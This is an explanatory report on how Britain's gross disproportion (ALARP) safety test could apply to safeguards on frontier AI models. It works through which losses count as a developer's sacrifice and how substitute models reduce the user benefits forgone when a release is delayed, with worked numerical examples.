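# Replaceability of AI benefits when a single developer adopts costly safeguards

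## The gross disproportion test and the benefits claimed against safeguards

Under the gross disproportion test in British health and safety law, an organisation that creates a risk must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers usually call this standard ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", while statutes tend to say "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the two phrases as near-synonyms in its guide *ALARP "at a glance"*.

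Some safety researchers now propose the same test for frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. When a developer holds back a model, it loses revenue, and would-be users lose whatever they would have done with the model. The developer may count the users' loss as a reason not to hold back. But if users can do most of the same work with a rival's model or last year's model, most of the claimed loss never happens.

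### The rule in Edwards

The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 decision of the English Court of Appeal about the safety of an underground road. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from the British advice charity CASCAIDr, an owner in breach could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

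Lord Justice Asquith read that phrase as narrower than "physically possible". In the passage that HSE quotes to its inspectors, he has the owner weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner succeeds only by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker said in the same case that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

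The duty holder is the party under such a duty, which in the case of AI is the developer of the model. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk. The burden of proof matters as much as the weighing of costs and benefits, and it falls on the duty holder. The law presumes that the duty holder will adopt a safeguard, and the duty holder has to rebut that presumption. HSE points out that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs, whereas the gross disproportion test can require a measure even when they don't. In HSE's two easy cases, spending £1 million is obviously disproportionate if it spares five employees bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

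Most workplace decisions do not require an explicit comparison of risk and sacrifice. Where an industry has recognised good practice, HSE expects duty holders to follow it or to show that their alternative controls the risk at least as well. The comparison is for complex cases, high hazards and new technologies that have no established practice. Frontier AI belongs in that last group, which is one reason an argument about costs can carry more weight there than in a mature industry.

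### The disproportion factor

HSE quantifies "gross" with a disproportion factor, the number of times a measure's cost may exceed its safety benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* illustrates this with a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, injure 40 permanently and 100 seriously, and leave 200 with slight injuries. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant has a lifetime of 25 years. For each kind of harm, HSE multiplies the number of people by the value of preventing one case, the yearly probability of an explosion, and the 25 years.

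| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case (2003) | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

On these valuations the explosion would do about £37 million of harm. It has a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening during the plant's life, so eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. The company may still have to spend far more than that. HSE says the disproportion factor should reflect the severity of such an explosion, but is unlikely to exceed 10. It therefore considers spending up to about £93,000, ten times the benefit, potentially reasonable. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

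Suppose someone offers the plant a system that eliminates the risk for £50,000. The system costs 5.4 times what it is worth, so an ordinary analysis would reject it, but the gross disproportion test with a factor of 10 would require it. At £200,000 the ratio is about 21.5, a little more than twice that factor, and the company has an argument for refusing, though not a secure one. HSE warns that some inputs to these calculations are uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the analysis already uses the extreme value of such an input, a cost that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin is not compelling evidence against the measure.

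The number 10 has no special authority, and HSE has no formula for deriving the factor from the level of risk. HSE believes the factor should rise with the risk but concedes that no authoritative case law settles the point. It expects the parties to argue for a factor based on the circumstances, including the factors that others have applied to comparable hazards.

HSE also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a justification for an intolerable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Arguments about sacrifice apply only to risks between these limits. A developer could not use a model's benefits, however large, to justify releasing it if it posed an intolerable risk.

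### The standing of the test in AI

The gross disproportion test is used in other industries and is only a proposal for frontier model releases. As far as recent reviews of the field show, no AI law or company framework requires a developer to adopt every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model performance that trigger particular protections. These thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk without specifying how likely or severe the harm is, so anyone applying the gross disproportion test lacks a ready figure for the risk side. Some company frameworks mention benefits. Ziosi and colleagues cite Meta's 2025 framework, which pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic's 2025 framework, which weighs risks and benefits in defining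 deployment standards. They describe these as limited references to cost and benefit, and such references fall well short of a presumption that the safeguard prevails. Company criteria can be even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, terms the assessment describes as vague and discretionary.

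The test does apply to AI in the workplace. According to HSE's page about AI, British law already requires employers to reduce the risks from AI that affects health and safety at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. The nearest thing to an AI statute containing the test comes from the Australian state of New South Wales. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026* describes a duty on businesses to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of algorithms, AI, automation or online platforms does not put workers at risk. The state's definition of "reasonably practicable", set out in SafeWork NSW's *Reasonably practicable*, includes whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". Most of the Act had not come into force by April 2026, and its duties apply to businesses that use AI at work, not to a developer's decision to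 release a model to the public.

Academics have proposed going further. While the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended ALARP as a "third way" between two drafts. The Commission wanted developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the Parliament preferred "as far as technically feasible". The paper objected that "as far as possible" is not meant literally, and that in practice a vaguely defined state of the art would set the level of risk.

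Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want to bring ALARP into safety cases for frontier AI, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They want this partly because risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The severity of the end of humanity looks infinite, so even a negligible probability of it would seem to rule out deployment. Under ALARP, they argue, whoever owns the risk may deploy once the sacrifice needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This works only if someone first puts a finite value on the catastrophe, since no sacrifice is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and industry standards from which engineers in other fields derive their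 safety requirements.

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, because it has difficulty accounting for public goods and for harms that are hard to measure. The gross disproportion test has some of the same problems. However, HSE expects many comparisons to be settled by judgement and common sense, and it treats a cost-benefit analysis as only one consideration among several.

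### How user benefits become a cost

Many safeguards on a frontier model mainly require staff time and computing, but the ones at issue here also limit use of the model. A developer may delay a release for some months while it tests the model or builds defences. It may give access only to vetted users, such as security firms whose identity and purpose it has checked, while everyone else waits. Or it may open the model to everyone behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests but also mistakenly blocks some harmless ones, such as a nursing student's question about a poison.

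The case against such a safeguard is roughly that it prevents or postpones valuable things the model would have let people do, and that this loss, counted as part of the sacrifice, is large enough to make the disproportion gross. The worry is fair, and *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a paper on complex models in safety-critical engineering, opens its argument with the point that too much pessimism prevents advances that could benefit society. A court might not admit the loss, since HSE counts only costs that the duty holder itself incurs. A reviewer who does admit it still needs to know how large it is.

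The first figure to hand is usually the gross benefit, which is all the value that users would get from the withheld model. The figure that belongs in the comparison is the forgone benefit, the value that users lose after they have turned to the best substitute open to them. Replaceability is the share of the gross benefit that substitutes supply, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Hence:

forgone benefit = gross benefit × (1 − replaceability)

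How much of the gross benefit users would lose depends on whether only one developer acts. A law that delayed every developer's new model at once would also take away the newest competing products, making the benefits less replaceable.

Substitutes come in four kinds:

- The developer's own older models usually remain on sale, and they lack only what the new model adds.
- Competitors' models may already match the withheld model, or may reach its level after a lag, the time between one model reaching a capability and a substitute reaching it.
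- Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so access to them does not depend on one company's service.
- Narrow tools are systems built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures, and for that task they may do as well as a general model or better.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in 2026 provides some evidence of how much users actually switch to such alternatives.

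Developers already make such comparisons when they assess danger. Ziosi and colleagues note that many developers report marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a stated baseline. The baseline may be the company's own previous model or its competitors' models. The substitutes that preserve benefits for users can also bring back part of the risk that the safeguard averted, which this report calls risk displacement.

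Replaceability can determine whether a developer must adopt a safeguard. In a hypothetical case, a three-month delay removes a risk worth £5 million, the disproportion factor is 10, and users would have gained £100 million of value from the model in those months. The example ignores the developer's own costs and any risk displacement. If the developer may count the gross benefit, the sacrifice is 20 times the safety benefit, and the developer may refuse to delay. If substitutes supply 80% of the value, the forgone benefit is £20 million, the ratio drops to 4, and the developer must delay. The answer changes at a replaceability of 0.5, where users lose £50 million. With a disproportion factor of 5, it changes at 0.75, so a reviewer who accepts a lower factor needs stronger evidence of substitution before insisting on the delay.

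## Deciding whose losses count as sacrifice

In the hypothetical three-month delay, the developer wanted to count £100 million of value that users would have gained. HSE counts only the duty holder's own costs, and gives costs to members of the public as an example of what to leave out. None of the £100 million therefore belongs in the calculation, whether or not users have substitutes.

An analyst has to choose between two accounts of the sacrifice before considering replaceability. The duty-holder account includes only the developer's own losses, while the society-wide account includes everyone's losses, minus any gains others make as a result.

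### The duty-holder account

HSE lets a duty holder count what it spends on installing, operating and maintaining a measure, and on training people to use it. The duty holder can also count business losses from shutting a plant solely to put the measure in place, and continuing losses if the measure slows production. An AI developer might have similar losses from delaying a release or from using a filter that turns some customers away. Only costs that the measure requires count, so a developer that needs three months of testing cannot count losses from six.

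Britain's Health and Safety Executive ignores whether a company can afford a safety measure or whether a project would remain viable, because it wants the same standard for every company. A start-up could count the income it would lose during a delay as a sacrifice, but it could not use the threat of bankruptcy as a reason to avoid the delay.

For HSE, sacrifice also means a cost that the duty holder cannot recover. Its example is an oil platform that stops pumping while engineers work on it. The company sells the oil later, so it may not count the oil's value. It may count the interest on the postponed income, its running costs during the work and any extra running costs at the end of the platform's life. This applies when a plant's life depends on operating time rather than calendar time.

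A delayed AI model could fall on either side of that line. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case expected to earn £20 million a month for twelve months, until a successor replaced the model. If the model and its successor are both delayed by three months, the model still sells for twelve months, but £60 million of the revenue arrives a year late. At 3.5%, the lowest rate at which HSE lets duty holders discount future costs, a year's interest on that sum is £2.1 million. If the successor arrives on its original date, the developer loses the whole £60 million. Rivals keep releasing better models, so a late launch probably shortens the time most commercial models are on sale, but the developer should have to show that this is true of its own.

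The developer must then subtract from its loss whatever the measure saves it. Serving customers takes a lot of computing, and a developer with no customers for a model can save money on it or use the capacity for something else. If serving them would have cost £24 million, the loss falls from £60 million to £36 million. The limit in the hypothetical case was £50 million, ten times the value of the risk removed, so the loss would no longer excuse the developer from the delay.

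Network Rail, which runs Britain's mainline tracks, once asked for discretion over whether to subtract commercial gains of this kind. The rail regulator, then called the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR), refused on the grounds that spending avoided because of a safety investment reduces the cost of that investment (ORR, *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA) in support of safety-related investment*, 2008).

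Scheduling can shrink the loss further. When lost production is a strong reason for refusing a measure, HSE expects the duty holder to show that phasing the work, or fitting it into planned downtime, would not change the balance. HSE also says that a measure may be reasonably practicable during planned maintenance even if it does not justify a special shutdown. An AI developer might be able to run some of the tests while training continues or while it waits for data-centre capacity, and could then count only the remaining delay as a loss.

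### Why easy switching raises the developer's loss

The duty-holder account does not count users' forgone benefit, so replaceability cannot lower the sacrifice by reducing that loss. It does, however, increase the developer's lost income. Customers can leave and stop paying the developer if a rival's model is just as good, whereas most customers without an alternative will keep paying for the developer's older model or wait for the new one.

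Some of those customers will not come back. Suppose one who pays £100 a month signs a one-year contract with a rival during a three-month delay. The developer loses £1,200, but HSE says only production lost during the delay counts, which would limit the claim to £300. The developer might reply that the other £900 is a continuing loss caused by the measure, a category HSE also accepts. That argument would be new, because HSE wrote these rules for industrial plants and its checklist mentions market share only as something a company might lose after an accident.

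### What other safety regulators allow

Rail regulators have had to consider whether to count public losses, because work on a railway can leave passengers without trains. When ORR consulted the industry in 2007 and 2008, the watchdog Passenger Focus found it "odd" to include benefits to third parties but not their costs. It added that a change might impose costs on a train's owner, operator and maintainer when only one of them was the duty holder. Network Rail wanted to consider costs to other duty holders with which it had contracts. ORR rejected both requests. In its view, the legal test compares the net costs to duty holders with the safety benefits to society.

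ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA) in support of safety-related investment* (2016) applied this rule to substitutes. It excluded passengers' inconvenience and the cost of alternative transport unless the duty holder bore them. It did count compensation the duty holder paid, such as Network Rail's payments to train companies for revenue lost when it closes a track for engineering work. By the same logic, a developer could count refunds it owed to business customers for a late model, but not what those customers spent on a competitor's model.

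The British guidance is changing. In *ORR's review of approaches to assessing the costs and benefits*, Godfrey and Hines (2025) announced that ORR had withdrawn its cost-benefit guidance in favour of the rail industry's own, because having several sources could confuse people. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors and had archived the old ones from 2001. Neither ORR nor HSE rejected the rule about whose costs count in these announcements.

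Pipeline companies still calculate the sacrifice in the old way. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British onshore pipeline operators, gives a fictional example in which a company considers replacing 300 metres of pipe. The pipe costs £750,000 and a temporary diversion costs £250,000. The calculation doesn't include losses to the pipeline's customers. The diversion presumably keeps the supply running, so the company pays to prevent those losses and counts the payment as its own cost. A developer could similarly pay for its customers to use another company's model in the meantime.

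The guidance for other hazardous industries is no more generous:

- For major hazard sites, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* compares the duty holder's "net sacrifice" with benefits that include lower costs for the emergency services. Savings to the public therefore count in favour of a measure, while losses to the public do not count against it.
- Australia's offshore petroleum regulator takes a strict view of cost. The criterion in NOPSEMA's *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022) is "reasonably practicable not reasonably affordable", and the regulator does not let a project's budget or viability limit the justifiable cost.
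- For nuclear plants, HSE records a special starting point from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, but it concerns the disproportion factor and not whose costs to include.

Australian rail law has the most open wording. *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), a guideline from the national rail safety regulator, ONRSR, explains that the duty holder must weigh "all relevant matters", including the cost associated with ways of reducing the risk. The statute does not specify who bears that cost, so a developer facing similar wording could argue that it includes users' losses. The guideline does not support that argument. The costs it lists are purchase, installation, maintenance, operation and any effect on productivity, minus savings. ONRSR adapted the guideline from one for Australia's general work safety law, so regulators of other workplaces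 may well interpret that law the same way.

None of these regulators invites a duty holder to count benefits the public loses. Such losses are more likely to count when a public body makes the decision. According to ONRSR's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis Requirement*, the Australian regulator must itself carry out a cost-benefit analysis and consult affected parties for certain types of decision. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A5.3 Rail Appraisal* sets out the British government's method for appraising rail projects, which measures effects on wider society.

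The Australian industry body RISSB defends a division of this kind in *Safe Decisions* (2016). It distinguishes the principles that duty holders apply from those that lawmakers apply, because government has different authority and responsibilities. For example, RISSB holds that lawmakers may consider public anxiety about accidents, but duty holders should leave it out of the test. If AI regulation followed the same pattern, users' losses would matter when a legislature decided whether to delay models by law, but not when a developer argued that a safeguard was too costly.

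### The society-wide account

The courts have not ruled out a wider reading. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider in judging gross disproportion. In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith described a sacrifice of money, time or trouble without saying that the owner alone had to make it. A legislature that brought the test into AI law could also define sacrifice to include losses to anyone.

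When a customer moves to a competitor, the developer loses income and the competitor gains it. This transfer leaves society as a whole no poorer, so adding users' losses to the developer's would overstate society's loss. Society does lose the benefit that users forgo and any resources that the switch wastes, such as the hours a customer spends adapting its software. Money the developer spends on the safeguard itself, such as testers' wages, is a loss to both the developer and society.

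Take a hypothetical customer who would have paid £100 a month for a withheld model and got £300 of value from it. The customer moves to a rival that also charges £100 but provides only £260 of value. Either company would spend £40 on computing to serve this customer, and switching takes £10 worth of the customer's time. For the first month, the two accounts look like this:

| Effect of the switch | Duty-holder account | Society-wide account |
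|---|---|---|
| Developer loses £100 of income | £100 | £0 (the rival gains it) |
| Developer saves £40 of computing | −£40 | £0 (the rival spends it) |
| Customer gets £40 less value | £0 | £40 |
| Customer spends time switching | £0 | £10 |
| Sacrifice | £60 | £50 |

The totals are close only because of the numbers in this example. If the rival's model were as good as the withheld one, the developer would still lose £60, but the loss to society would fall to £10. Suppose instead that there is no rival, and the customer keeps paying £100 for the developer's older model, which costs the same to run and provides £200 of value. The developer loses nothing, and society loses £100. A higher price at the rival would not change the loss to society, because the extra money would be another transfer, from the customer to the rival.

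A developer can inflate its claim by adding its own losses to the customer's. Adding its £100 of lost income to the customer's £300 of value would give £400, but the true loss to society is £50. The £300 is what the model is worth to the customer before paying for it, so the sum counts the price twice, and it also leaves out the rival.

A society-wide account must also specify which countries it covers. If an American developer's customers move to a Chinese competitor, the United States loses profits that China gains. This is a loss if the analyst counts only the United States, but a transfer if the analyst counts the whole world. Catastrophic risks from AI would cross national borders, so an analyst who counts lives saved everywhere has little reason to count profits in only one country.

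### The case for each account

The duty-holder account suits the usual situation in safety law, where a company creates a risk for other people and the question is how much it must give up to protect them. If customers' benefits counted, the maker of any popular product could use them as a reason to expose its workers or neighbours to more danger. The company's own costs are also easier to check. A developer has records of its sales and expenses, but it can only estimate what its model is worth to users, and it has an incentive to estimate high.

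The account works badly, though, when customers can switch easily. Every developer in a competitive market could truthfully say that delaying alone would cost it a large part of its income. Each might then escape the safeguard, even though users would lose very little if any one developer adopted it alone.

Counting only the developer's losses also gives the wrong result when a model earns nothing. A charity that gives away a diagnostic model has no income to lose, so a delay would cost it almost nothing, however many patients depended on the model. The gross disproportion test could then require the charity to delay for a tiny reduction in risk.

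One HSE rule might help in extreme cases. If a business could not achieve its "very essence or ethos" without a certain design, HSE could not stop the business from going ahead by rejecting that design, and would instead ask how to reduce the design's risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, and a three-month delay would seldom defeat the whole purpose of an AI company. The rule also protects the duty holder's business, not the people who rely on it.

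The society-wide account solves the problems of the competitive developer and the charity, and it answers Passenger Focus's complaint that public benefits count while public costs do not. But it depends on estimates of user value that are hard to verify, and it weighs benefits to some people against risks to others. A train passenger enjoys the service and bears much of its risk, but the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. The disproportion factor partly answers this objection by favouring the people at risk. Whether users' losses should ever excuse a developer from adopting a safeguard is a moral question.

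The duty-holder account is the better guide to how a British safety regulator would treat a claim today, but the society-wide account is better for judging the losses a delay causes. A developer's income is a poor measure of what users lose. The society-wide account is also the only one in which replaceability makes the sacrifice smaller.

### Late benefits and lost benefits

HSE applies its distinction between deferred and lost production only to the duty holder, but the distinction is also useful for users' losses. If a research result worth £1 million arrives three months late and is still worth as much, the benefit is only deferred, and the delay costs £8,750 in interest at 3.5% a year. An accounting firm that would have saved £10,000 of staff time every month loses £30,000 over the same period, because its staff will already have worked those hours by the time of the release.

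A medical benefit can be partly deferred and partly lost. Suppose a model would lead to a treatment that saves ten patients a month, and delaying the model by three months delays the treatment equally. Doctors will have the treatment from then on, but 30 patients die waiting for it. An analyst who treated the whole benefit as deferred, and counted only interest on it, would miss those deaths. At the 2003 value that HSE puts on preventing a death, they amount to about £40 million. If researchers using another model could have found the treatment only two weeks late, about five patients would die waiting, a loss of about £6.7 million.

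Where such deaths go in the calculation also matters. Suppose the safeguard would prevent four deaths from misuse of the model, and the disproportion factor is 10. If the 30 patients count as part of the sacrifice, the developer must still delay, because 30 is less than 10 times four. In effect, each patient's life gets a tenth of the weight of a life saved by the safeguard. On the duty-holder account, the patients' deaths do not count as sacrifice.

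Subtracting the 30 deaths from the safety benefit would give every life the same weight, and the delay would then fail because it leads to more deaths than it prevents. HSE already makes a similar subtraction when a measure moves a hazard from one group to another. If a ventilation system clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them outside, HSE subtracts the added risk to the public from the system's benefit. The developer did not create the patients' disease, so subtracting their deaths would extend HSE's rule beyond its present scope.

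## Comparing the world with and without the safeguard

On the society-wide account, an analyst has to estimate how much worse off a safeguard leaves users. To do this, the analyst compares two versions of the same months, one in which the developer releases the model as planned and one in which the safeguard is in place. Governments make a similar comparison when they appraise public spending, because some of the results attributed to a new road or training scheme might have happened without it.

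### Describing the two worlds

The analyst first needs to know exactly what the developer is withholding, from whom and for how long. During a three-month delay, business customers who are already testing the model may keep or lose access. The delay may end on a fixed date or only when the model passes its tests. If it depends on the tests, the analyst needs several possible lengths and a probability for each. If the developer would have spent one of the three months fixing faults anyway, the safeguard accounts for only two months of the delay.

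Even without the safeguard, the model would have a price, usage limits and ordinary filters, and people would need time to start using it. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied three releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps and developers send requests to hundreds of models. Use of each new model jumped at release and settled within a few weeks, so the first month is probably worth a little less than later ones.

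Competitors may react when the safeguard delays a launch. They might launch earlier to win the waiting customers, or raise their prices. They might also lack the computing capacity to serve everyone who comes to them, a limit that Fradkin thinks may be important in this market. Or they might slow down, if they were racing to match the delayed launch. The analyst should forecast these reactions and keep everything else the same in both worlds.

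The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guide to appraising public spending, similarly requires civil servants to compare each proposal with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if the government does not adopt it. Business as usual "does not mean doing nothing", since people and organisations will keep pursuing their aims in other ways. The description also has to be fair, because an unduly bleak one makes any proposal look good. A regulator who favours a delay may be tempted to understate users' losses, and a developer may overstate them.

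### Calculating the forgone benefit

The next step is to list the benefits by type of use, such as programming, legal drafting or medical research, because each has different substitutes. For each use and each month, V is the value users get with the model, and A is the value they get from the best substitute open to them, after the cost of switching. Then:

forgone benefit = sum over all uses and months of d × (V − A)

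The discount factor d gives later months slightly less weight, which hardly matters for a short delay. The UK government sets a standard discount rate of 3.5% a year, and 1.5% for effects on life and health.

V and A must use the same baseline. A convenient one is a user who has no AI model or narrow tool for the job and either does it by hand or leaves it undone. Both values should also measure what the product is worth to the user before subtracting its price, since the payment is a transfer. If the substitute costs more to run than the withheld model, the extra cost is a separate loss.

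Replaceability, r, is A divided by V. It has three components:

r = (s × q) − k

Here s is the share of users able to switch, weighted by how much they value the model. The substitute's quality, q, is the fraction of the model's value that switchers get from it, and k is the switching cost as a fraction of V. If V is £10 million in a month, s is 0.8, q is 0.9 and k is 0.04, then r is 0.68 and users lose £3.2 million. Most switching costs fall in the first month. Once they end, r rises to 0.72 and the monthly loss drops to £2.8 million.

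Splitting r this way helps a reviewer see what a claim depends on. In the earlier hypothetical three-month delay, the answer changed at a replaceability of 0.5. The UK government calls such a threshold a switching value. With q at 0.9 and k at 0.04, replaceability reaches 0.5 only if users who account for 60% of the value can switch.

#### Where users would go

Users of a withheld model may switch to several different alternatives. Economists measure this with the diversion ratio, the share of a withdrawn product's users who move to a given alternative. If all users value the model equally, the ratios for all the alternatives add up to s.

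Fradkin found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but he saw no obvious change in the use of competing models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. This early evidence suggests that if Anthropic had withheld the new model, most of its users would have stayed with the old one. For these users, A would be the value of the developer's own older model.

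By contrast, use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly after its release without an obvious fall in the use of any model Fradkin compared it with. He interprets this as growth in the market. Some of that use might not have happened without the new model, so the analyst can't assume that users had a close substitute. His data cover only three months of 2025 and come mostly from programming and role-playing apps. He also acknowledges that other events could have affected demand at the same time.

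#### How good the substitute is

A benchmark score is a poor measure of q. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Open-weight models reached about 90% of the performance of closed models, which customers can use only as a service. Open-weight models cost $0.23 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $1.86 for closed models. Closed models still handled about 80% of all tokens.

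A customer who knows both options and pays the higher price must value the difference at at least $1.63 per million tokens. This figure is rough because the two prices are averages over many models and tasks. The paper attributes the premium to reliability, integration with other software and the wish to avoid migration costs. Some of the premium therefore reflects switching costs (k) rather than q, so an analyst who derives q from these prices and then deducts k would count those costs twice.

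The value of a slightly worse substitute also depends on how it is used. *Additionality Guide* (Dancer, 2014), written for England's Homes and Communities Agency, describes several ways to account for quality in public projects. One is to count only output that meets a minimum standard, such as homes fit to live in. A drug company that must translate its labels to a legal standard may get nothing from a model that falls just short of it, while a tourist reading a menu would lose very little by using the same model.

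#### What switching costs

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists chat history and personalisation among the things users cannot easily take to another provider. Users who stay with the developer's older model keep most of these things, so that model may be the best substitute even when a rival's model is better.

Suppose a customer values the withheld model at £100 a month, the older model at £80 and a rival's model at £90, and switching to the rival has a one-off cost of £15. For a one-month delay, the customer does better with the older model, which gives £80 against the rival's £75. Over three months, the rival gives £255 and the older model £240. The best substitute therefore depends on the length of the delay, so the analyst should choose it for the whole period rather than month by month.

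### Deadweight, additionality and displacement

The UK Treasury's terms fit AI if the analyst treats the release of the model as the public project. Deadweight means the outcomes that would have happened without the project. For a model, this is A, the value that users could get from substitutes. Additionality means the outcomes that happen because of the project, which for a model is V minus A. The additionality of releasing a model is therefore the same quantity as the benefit forgone by withholding it.

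Displacement is the extent to which better outcomes in one place are offset by worse outcomes nearby, as when a subsidy lures businesses from the next town. A new model does something similar when it takes customers from a rival. Those customers would otherwise have got value from the rival's product, and A already includes that value. Subtracting displacement as well would count it twice. (The Green Book also uses the word "substitution", but for firms that replace one type of worker with another to benefit from a policy, which has nothing to do with replaceability.)

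How much displacement an analyst finds depends on how widely they look. Dancer reports estimates for City Challenge, an English programme for regenerating run-down areas. For its development projects, displacement was 17% within the City Challenge areas but 91% across the United Kingdom. Similarly, an analyst who looks only at a developer's own customers will miss the value those customers would have got elsewhere.

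Dancer also shows why an analyst must apply the same adjustments to both worlds. In one example, a business support scheme creates 500 jobs. A tenth of them go to people outside the area, and half of the remaining 450 come at the expense of other local jobs. Extra local spending then adds 15%, for a total of 259. Without the scheme, the same businesses would have created 80 jobs, which the same adjustments reduce to 41. The scheme therefore adds 218 jobs, but subtracting the unadjusted 80 would give only 179. For an AI model, an analyst who deducts from V the time users spend checking its mistakes must make the same deduction from A.

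The UK government requires civil servants to assume that everyone who takes a new job leaves another one, unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary. This amounts to a replaceability of 1. The same assumption would be too strict for AI models in general, since a new model may do some things that no existing product can. But it shows that a government can put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a benefit is new.

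### Errors the comparison prevents

#### Counting the value of all AI

The largest estimates of AI's benefits usually describe the whole technology. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used online experiments to estimate how much American adults would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average in March 2026 was $124.50, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million users.

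The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page with results from July 2026, asks people whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot". Respondents have to imagine a month without any chatbot, but a user whose developer withholds one new model still has all the others.

A developer with a tenth of the market might claim that a three-month delay would lose $4.3 billion in benefits, which is a tenth of three months' worth of the $172 billion annual total. If its customers could get 95% of that value from older models and competitors, they would lose only $215 million. An analyst could still use the $4.3 billion as V, provided they then subtract A, the value customers would get from those alternatives.

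#### Subtracting substitutes twice

Developers often describe a new model by how much better it is than the last one. That figure already leaves out what the older model provides. Suppose a user would get £100 of value from the new model, £80 from the older model and £90 from a rival's model, compared with doing the job by hand. The user loses £10 if the developer withholds the new model. An analyst can reach that answer from either of two starting points:

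| Starting point | V | A (rival's model) | Replaceability | Forgone benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the job by hand | £100 | £90 | 0.9 | £10 |
| Using the older model | £20 | £10 | 0.5 | £10 |

The two rows give the same loss but different replaceability. An analyst who combines £20 from one row with 0.9 from the other gets a forgone benefit of £2, a fifth of the true figure. A replaceability estimate is therefore useful only if its source states the starting point. The UK government advises civil servants to show the full costs and benefits of business as usual instead of setting them to zero and presenting only differences. If an analyst likewise shows V and A separately, a reviewer can check that both are measured from the same zero.

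#### Freezing the substitutes

The loss from delaying a model depends on any substitutes released during the delay as well as those already on sale. Suppose a model worth £10 million a month to users is delayed for six months, and the best current substitute provides £6 million a month. If no better substitute arrived, users would lose £24 million. If a rival released a model after two months that provided £9 million a month, they would lose £4 million in each of the first two months and £1 million in each of the other four, a total of £12 million.

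Dancer also distinguishes the baseline, which is the situation at the start, from the reference case, which is what would happen later without the project. In his example, an area has 8,000 jobs and would have 20,000 after ten years with a project. That is an increase of 12,000, but if employment would have reached 15,000 anyway, the project adds only 5,000 jobs. If employment would have fallen to 5,000, the project adds 15,000. Substitutes for an AI model can also get worse, for instance if a company retires an older model during the delay.

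#### Averaging over different users

Some users lose much more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median user wanted $11.40 to give up chatbots for a month, less than a tenth of the average. A fairly small group of users therefore accounts for most of the value, and if those users have poor substitutes, an average over all users will hide most of the loss.

In a hypothetical example, a model has 900 casual users who each get £10 of value a month from it and can replace 90% of that value, and 100 specialists who each get £500 and can replace 40%. Without the model, the casual users lose £900 a month between them and the specialists lose £30,000. Weighted by value, replaceability is only about 48%. The average user can replace 85%, but applying that average to the total value of £59,000 would put the loss at only £8,850.

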